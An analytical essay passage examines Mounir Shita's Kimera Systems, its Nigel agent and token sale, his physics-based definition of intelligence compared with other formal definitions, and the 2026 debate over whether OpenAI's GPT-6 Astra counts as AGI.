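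His point about failure is useful for judging Kimera. Ether lost most of its value during 2018, so a token sale that year could have failed even if the technology was excellent. A successful sale would have been equally weak evidence of the technology's quality, since SingularityNET raised its $36 million in 60 seconds, too quickly for buyers to learn much about the software.

### The targets and what followed

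By July 2018 the sale was behind schedule. The promotional article *Kimera Systems* reported that the pre-sale bonus was still available, but that the main sale had no date because the company was awaiting Regulation A+ approval from the SEC. Companies apply for this approval by filing an offering statement on *Form 1-A*, which the SEC publishes. An offering of up to $50 million also required audited accounts, so a filing by Kimera would show much more about its finances than the white paper does. The article implies that Kimera had filed one but does not cite it.

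Kimera planned to release the agent's code in the first half of 2019 and the AGI Node in the second half, by which time it wanted annualized revenue of $3 million. It aimed for 1,000 nodes worldwide in the first half of 2020, then its first partnership with a device manufacturer and annualized revenue of $10 million in the second half. TheMichaelMatch wrote that Kimera hoped for tens of thousands of nodes within two or three years.

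The promotional posts predate all of these deadlines, so they cannot show whether Kimera met them. One later sign of activity comes from Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), who included a project called Nigel, presumably Kimera's, among the 72 active AGI projects they counted in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020 from openly published information. They separately listed projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little other activity, so they must have seen something more from Nigel. They did not test whether any project had achieved AGI.

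If this was Kimera's Nigel, the project outlasted the token campaign by about two years. Neither the survey's overview nor the promotional posts record how much the sale raised, whether the agent's code or the AGI Node was released, or when Shita stopped running the company. Kimera's legal status is easier to check, because the company incorporated in Oregon, which keeps a public register of businesses.

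## What has Shita argued about intelligence and AGI in his talks, interviews and articles?

The white paper for Kimera's token sale also contained a theory of intelligence. Shita used this theory to explain why one learning procedure should work in every domain, so his claim to AGI depends more on the theory than on any single demonstration of Nigel. Most of his talks and interviews on the subject survive only as announcements.

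The promotional article *Kimera Systems* announced that Shita would speak at BlockchainTalks in Amsterdam on 12 July 2018, but no transcript of that talk or of a technical webinar by Kimera has turned up. The Tech Academy, a coding school, interviewed him for episode 11 of its podcast. According to its notice, dated 11 June with no year, he argued for a general theory of intelligence as the basis of AI and contrasted Kimera's scientific approach with the more common engineering one. His latest appearance seems to be System Malfunction's *AI Critic*, an undated newsletter interview with a companion article. Its notice summarises his theory in one sentence and doesn't quote him.

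*Mounir Shita*, a draft in the personal workspace of Wikipedia user NickGilman, gives the fullest account of the theory. The username matches the name of Kimera's sales chief, so the draft is best read as the company's version. It cites the 2018 white paper for the central definition.

### From a cup to spacetime

According to NickGilman, Shita objected that researchers who start with the human brain, as many do, assume it is the only valid model of intelligence. He also objected that scientists still understand many brain functions too poorly to test them objectively. Bennett (2025) partly shares this concern in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence*, calling definitions based on human-level performance intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify.

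Shita started from the assumption that more intelligent creatures are better at achieving a variety of goals. To explain what achieving a goal means, he used the example of moving a cup from one side of a table to the other, which changes where the cup's particles are. The goal is therefore a state of the world, and reaching it means moving particles. He held that this is true of every goal, easy or complicated, and concluded that intelligence is "the process of changing the composition of spacetime".

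Much of this is plausible. Even learning French requires physical changes in the learner's brain. But some goals are to keep things as they are. A night guard who wants a painting to stay on the wall succeeds if it doesn't move, and on a quiet night the guard doesn't have to do anything to it.

The word "spacetime" is also a problem, because many physicists think of spacetime as a four-dimensional block that contains every event, past and future. In that picture, the block contains both the cup on the left at noon and the cup on the right a minute later. Moving the cup is one of the events in the block, so it can't also change the block. Shita may have meant only that matter is arranged differently at the later time. NickGilman calls this a "quantum physics approach", although nothing in the cup example depends on quantum mechanics.

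### Rivers and bulldozers

A river also changes the arrangement of matter when it carries sand to the sea and cuts valleys through rock, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. Shita's argument shows at most that achieving a goal requires moving particles. It doesn't follow that moving particles is intelligence, as the definition implies.

The definition also provides no way to measure intelligence. A bulldozer moves far more particles in an hour than a chess player does, so the amount of change can't be the measure. The definition also doesn't separate a goal from its side effects. Someone who slides a full cup across the table too quickly gets it to the other side but spills the coffee. "Without spilling" could be added to the goal, but people rarely list everything they want left alone, which matters a great deal for software meant to act without being asked.

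According to System Malfunction, Shita's "Theory of General Intelligence" now models a goal as "a physically realizable future state". This is an improvement because it excludes impossible goals and allows success to be tested by later comparing the world with that state. But it doesn't rule out a river having a goal, since its water also has a physically realizable future state, in the sea. The theory still needs an account of what makes one possible future the goal of the thing that brings it about.

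William James suggested in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a creature with a mind keeps the same goal and varies the means. A person who wants a cup moved will lift it over a book in the way, or ask someone else to pass it. A river flows around a rock, but it doesn't climb a hill to reach the sea on the other side. Shita's theory may include a condition like this, but the one-sentence summary does not.

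PodLM's *The Future of AI*, a machine-written podcast script, attributes a different definition to Shita, that intelligence means foreseeing what will happen and acting on the causes that lead to it. By this definition the river would not be intelligent, because it predicts nothing. But the script is poor evidence that the definition is Shita's, because it cites no source for it.

The same script mentions a talk at an unnamed research conference in 2022 and refers to books by Shita without giving their titles. Both it and PodLM's *The Future of AGI*, a similar script, describe a "Flexible Block Universe", in which intelligent agents can influence what spacetime contains, and a new particle, the "Causalon", that carries the force of agency. If these ideas are his, they may be an attempt to explain how agents could change a block that already contains everything. But physicists have never detected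 such a particle, and the ordinary forces in an arm are enough to move a cup without it. Both scripts also report that he alleges a secret US government AGI programme. Neither includes any evidence for it, and no independent source has been found for the allegation or for his having made it.

### How others have defined intelligence

Shita's opening assumption was already familiar in AI research. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turned the definition into a formula:

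Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and simpler ones get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A program that wins every game of chess and fails at everything else gets a low score.

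Unlike Shita's definition, this one gives degrees of intelligence. The river scores low because it behaves the same way whatever is rewarded. However, nobody can calculate the exact score, since no program can compute K for every environment.

Legg and Hutter also treat the agent as separate from the world, exchanging signals with it. But real agents are part of the physical world, and a robot can damage its own computer. Before Kimera's white paper, Orseau and Ring had already proposed a formal measure of intelligence that accounts for this in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). It applies to agents that are computed by their environment, can be modified by it, and must work within its limits of time and space.

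Alexander Wissner-Gross also started from physics. In his Edge essay *Intelligence As a Property*, he argues that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property and regard it as a process, which is close to Shita's wording. But Wissner-Gross also named a specific process, causal entropic forcing, which pushes a system towards states that keep the largest variety of futures open. For example, it tends to keep a pole balanced upright on a cart, because an upright pole can still fall either way, while a fallen pole has fewer possible futures. This may be a poor theory of human goals, since people often want one particular future, but a programmer can simulate it and see what happens.

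### From the definition to one algorithm

According to NickGilman, the theory "at the fundamental particle level" allowed Kimera to develop its single algorithm, but the draft doesn't explain how. The most natural explanation is that if every goal is a rearrangement of particles, achieving any goal requires knowing which actions cause which rearrangements, so a procedure that learns cause and effect in general would be useful for all goals.

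Even so, the definition doesn't provide a procedure for meeting it. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly but don't include a method for finding good moves. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning procedure does better than any other. A general learner therefore has to rely on assumptions about its world. Shita could reply that physics provides them, because chess, cooking and traffic all take place in the same physical world. That is a fair answer in principle, but Nigel worked with inputs like locations, calendar entries and whether a phone was on silent, rather than with particles. Nothing in the published accounts connects how it learned from those inputs to the theory of spacetime.

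The promotional article *Kimera Systems* calls the method a "Cause:Effect Subnet Model" and compares it to the work of Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award and had just published *The Book of Why*. The comparison is awkward because one of Pearl's main points in that book is that data alone cannot show what causes what. In the promoters' example of the bedroom light, Nigel learns that turning off the light leads to silencing the phone. More likely, both happen because the person is going to bed. If a power cut turned off the light at eight in the evening, Nigel might silence the phone of someone who is waiting for a call.

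Nigel had one way to learn more than observation allows. It could run a small experiment by silencing a phone and seeing whether the owner turned the sound back on. Kimera doesn't say in its published descriptions whether the algorithm used such corrections.

Shita also claimed that his algorithm could carry knowledge from one domain to another, for example from chess to poker or industrial control. This is a stronger claim than having one algorithm that can learn several domains. DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in December 2017, used a single algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, so nothing it learned about chess helped it with Go. Kimera's main evidence of transfer, the cinema test, covered only transfer from one cinema to other cinemas.

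### Control and privacy

Shita wanted the network to act on people's behalf. NickGilman compares the AGI Node to a brain that sees a closed door and tells the muscles to open it, with apps, services and devices as the muscles. For example, when dinner ends, the system should call a cab without the user having to request one or give a destination.

Each person would decide how much their agent could do on its own. For anything else, the system would send the right app to the person's phone and leave the decision to them. This is a sensible safeguard, but permission to act doesn't guarantee that the agent has understood what its user wants. Someone who lets it call cabs after dinner still depends on it to notice that everyone has ordered dessert. The setting also protects only the person who chooses it, although an agent that shares a location or cancels a meeting affects other people too.

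The company's answer on privacy was the open-source agent, which, according to the promotional post *KIMERA*, would give users complete control over their data. In 2017, Shita told BBC News that a racist's Nigel would become racist too, which remains his best-known remark about social effects. Little else from him on safety has been found, and nothing on how to stop a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

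### EraNova Global and large language models

Shita's current venture is EraNova Global, which System Malfunction describes as "a physics-first program of work on the nature of intelligence". The notice doesn't mention a product, staff or funding, so EraNova may be closer to a research project than to a company like Kimera.

The interviewer, who has known Shita for more than ten years, calls him a "30-year veteran AGI researcher", but Kimera said his research began in 2005. Even if the interview took place in 2026, thirty years of research would have begun in 1996, nine years before Kimera's date. The thirty years may include his earlier work in technology, but no source from the 1990s shows him working on AGI.

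The interview is titled *What Happens When Everyone Believes LLMs are AGI?* Large language models (LLMs) are trained on very large amounts of text and are the basis of today's chatbots and AI agents. The series features researchers who have met resistance for doubting that current systems lead to AGI, and the interviewer writes that Shita's early research "does not jibe" with those systems. The notice does not include Shita's reasons. The closest argument in his own words is his 2017 prediction that deep learning, as mere pattern recognition, was very unlikely to become AGI. This objection presumably applies to LLMs, which are a product of deep learning, but he made it before they were widely used.

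### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, some of the industry's most powerful people held the opposite view. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both companies profit from the belief that AI is advancing quickly, much as Kimera stood to profit from Nigel.

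Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The society, which has its own conference and journal, responded by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It included these scores:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
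| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive environments | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-3 is the test most relevant to Shita's theory. In it, an agent must work out the goal of an environment it has never seen, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions, all without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

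Other evidence is less complete. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra was then used to formalise and check it. Other experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the society published its comparison. The society warned against crediting one system with what several had done, and noted that the field has no accepted test for AGI. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and has since become less precise.

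Someone can reject Huang's claim without sharing Shita's doubts about deep learning. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). His laboratory is trying to overcome several remaining technical limits by building on current systems.

Astra's results count heavily against Shita's 2017 prediction, even if Astra falls short of AGI. Shita assumed that greater intelligence means achieving a greater variety of goals, and Astra, a product of deep learning, now achieves many different ones, including goals it has to discover for itself. His definition also covers LLMs, because a model that edits a file or sends an email moves particles and brings about a physically realisable future state. To exclude them, he would need to add a condition on how a system reaches its goals. He might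 require it to understand causes instead of repeating patterns, but he would then need a test that separates the two, and Astra has already done very well on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover what its actions do.
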